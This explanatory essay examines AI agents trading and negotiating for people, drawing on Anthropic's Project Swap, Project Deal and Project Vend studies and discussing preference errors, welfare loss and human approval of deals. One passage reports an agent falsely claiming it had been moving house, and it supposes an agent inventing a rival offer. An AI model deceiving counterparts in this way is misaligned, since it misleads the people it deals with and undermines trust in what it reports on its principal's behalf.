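Another participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how accurately Claude had guessed his preferences, but a second snowboard is usually worth much less than the first. An agent that values every unit of a good equally, as A and B do in the swap of X and Y, will buy duplicates.

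An agent can also mislead other people about its principal. While arranging for two employees to share a day with a dog, one agent said it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. This falsehood did no harm, but making up a rival offer would misrepresent the principal's disagreement payoff, even if the principal had never asked the agent to lie.

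Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understood their principals. Employees at six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. After a roughly five-minute chat about their reading tastes, each sent a Claude agent to a trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

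Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent would put about 27 in the right order, while random guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, but it leaves room for many bad trades. Suppose two agents swap books whenever each prefers the other's book for its own principal. If each agent has a 61% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

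| Result of the swap | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both readers prefer their new book | 37% |
| One reader prefers the new book and the other preferred the old one | 48% |
| Both readers preferred their old book | 15% |

The real swaps may well have turned out better than this. People were giving away books they no longer wanted, and an agent is probably less likely to confuse a reader's favourite with a book she would hate than to misrank two books she likes about equally.

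Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the participants. An invented example shows how to separate losses caused by missing information from those caused by poor trading. Suppose the best allocation of books based on readers' true rankings would score an average of 8 out of 10 with those readers. The best allocation based on the agents' rankings scores 6.5 when the readers judge it, and the agents' actual trades score 6.2. Missing information then accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 points lost, and poor trading for 0.3. Better bargaining could recover only the 0.3, so a longer interview would probably help more.

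Simulations can easily miss this kind of loss. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studies a simulated market made up entirely of AI agents and attributes lost welfare to the agents' mistakes. Without real customers, the simulation can't measure how well an agent understands a real person's wishes.

A ranking is better evidence about efficiency than about fairness. It can reveal a missed swap that both readers would have liked, but it doesn't show how much each would have gained, which is needed to apply the Nash rule.

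Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because the researchers themselves varied the instructions. Repetition also averages out the luck of individual conversations. But re-running the same trading floors can't show how agents would do for a different group of people.

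### Colleagues, small sums and a company that sells the models

The people in both experiments worked for the company that made their agents, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. They may have been unusually willing to trust Claude and forgive its mistakes. They also knew they would be trading with colleagues, which gave them a reason to care about more than price.

Anthropic says it didn't make the market in Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. In its earlier *Project Vend* (2025), employees who tried to take advantage of an AI shopkeeper goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A business that designed its agent to exploit weaker ones might gain much more than two or three dollars per sale.

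The survey results are difficult to apply to larger purchases because the sums were small. Few people would investigate a $3 difference in the price of a used item, but many would compare prices before buying a car. These buyers might notice a bad deal more often, although each one they missed would cost them more.

Anthropic also sells both models, and evidence that Opus gets better deals than Haiku could help it sell Opus, the more expensive one. Random assignment still makes the price comparisons fairly credible, and participants didn't know which model they had in each market when they answered the survey. The result also fits the differences between models found in experiments with assigned values. The classification of aggressive instructions is less independent, since Claude conducted the interviews, did the bargaining and then judged the transcripts.

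No outside group appears to have repeated either experiment. *BazaarBench* (2026) cites Project Deal but studies repeated trades among language-model buyers and sellers. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studies AI advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiations with several parties. A repetition in which strangers traded their own goods through models from several companies would be more informative, especially if each participant privately stated a price limit for every item after seeing it.

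Companies have also begun to let agents negotiate for them. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reports that agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY agreed on the price of a US Treasury trade, which people then approved. Microsoft had told its agent what would count as a satisfactory transaction. The agents found a price acceptable to both sides, but the trade does not show how that price divided the gains.

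Asking people to approve each deal would probably prevent mistakes such as the second snowboard, but it may do less to prevent an uneven split. In a randomised trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. The trial involved judgement calls that often have more than one reasonable answer, rather than buying or selling. But the owner of a broken bicycle also has little information for judging her agent's recommendation to accept $38.
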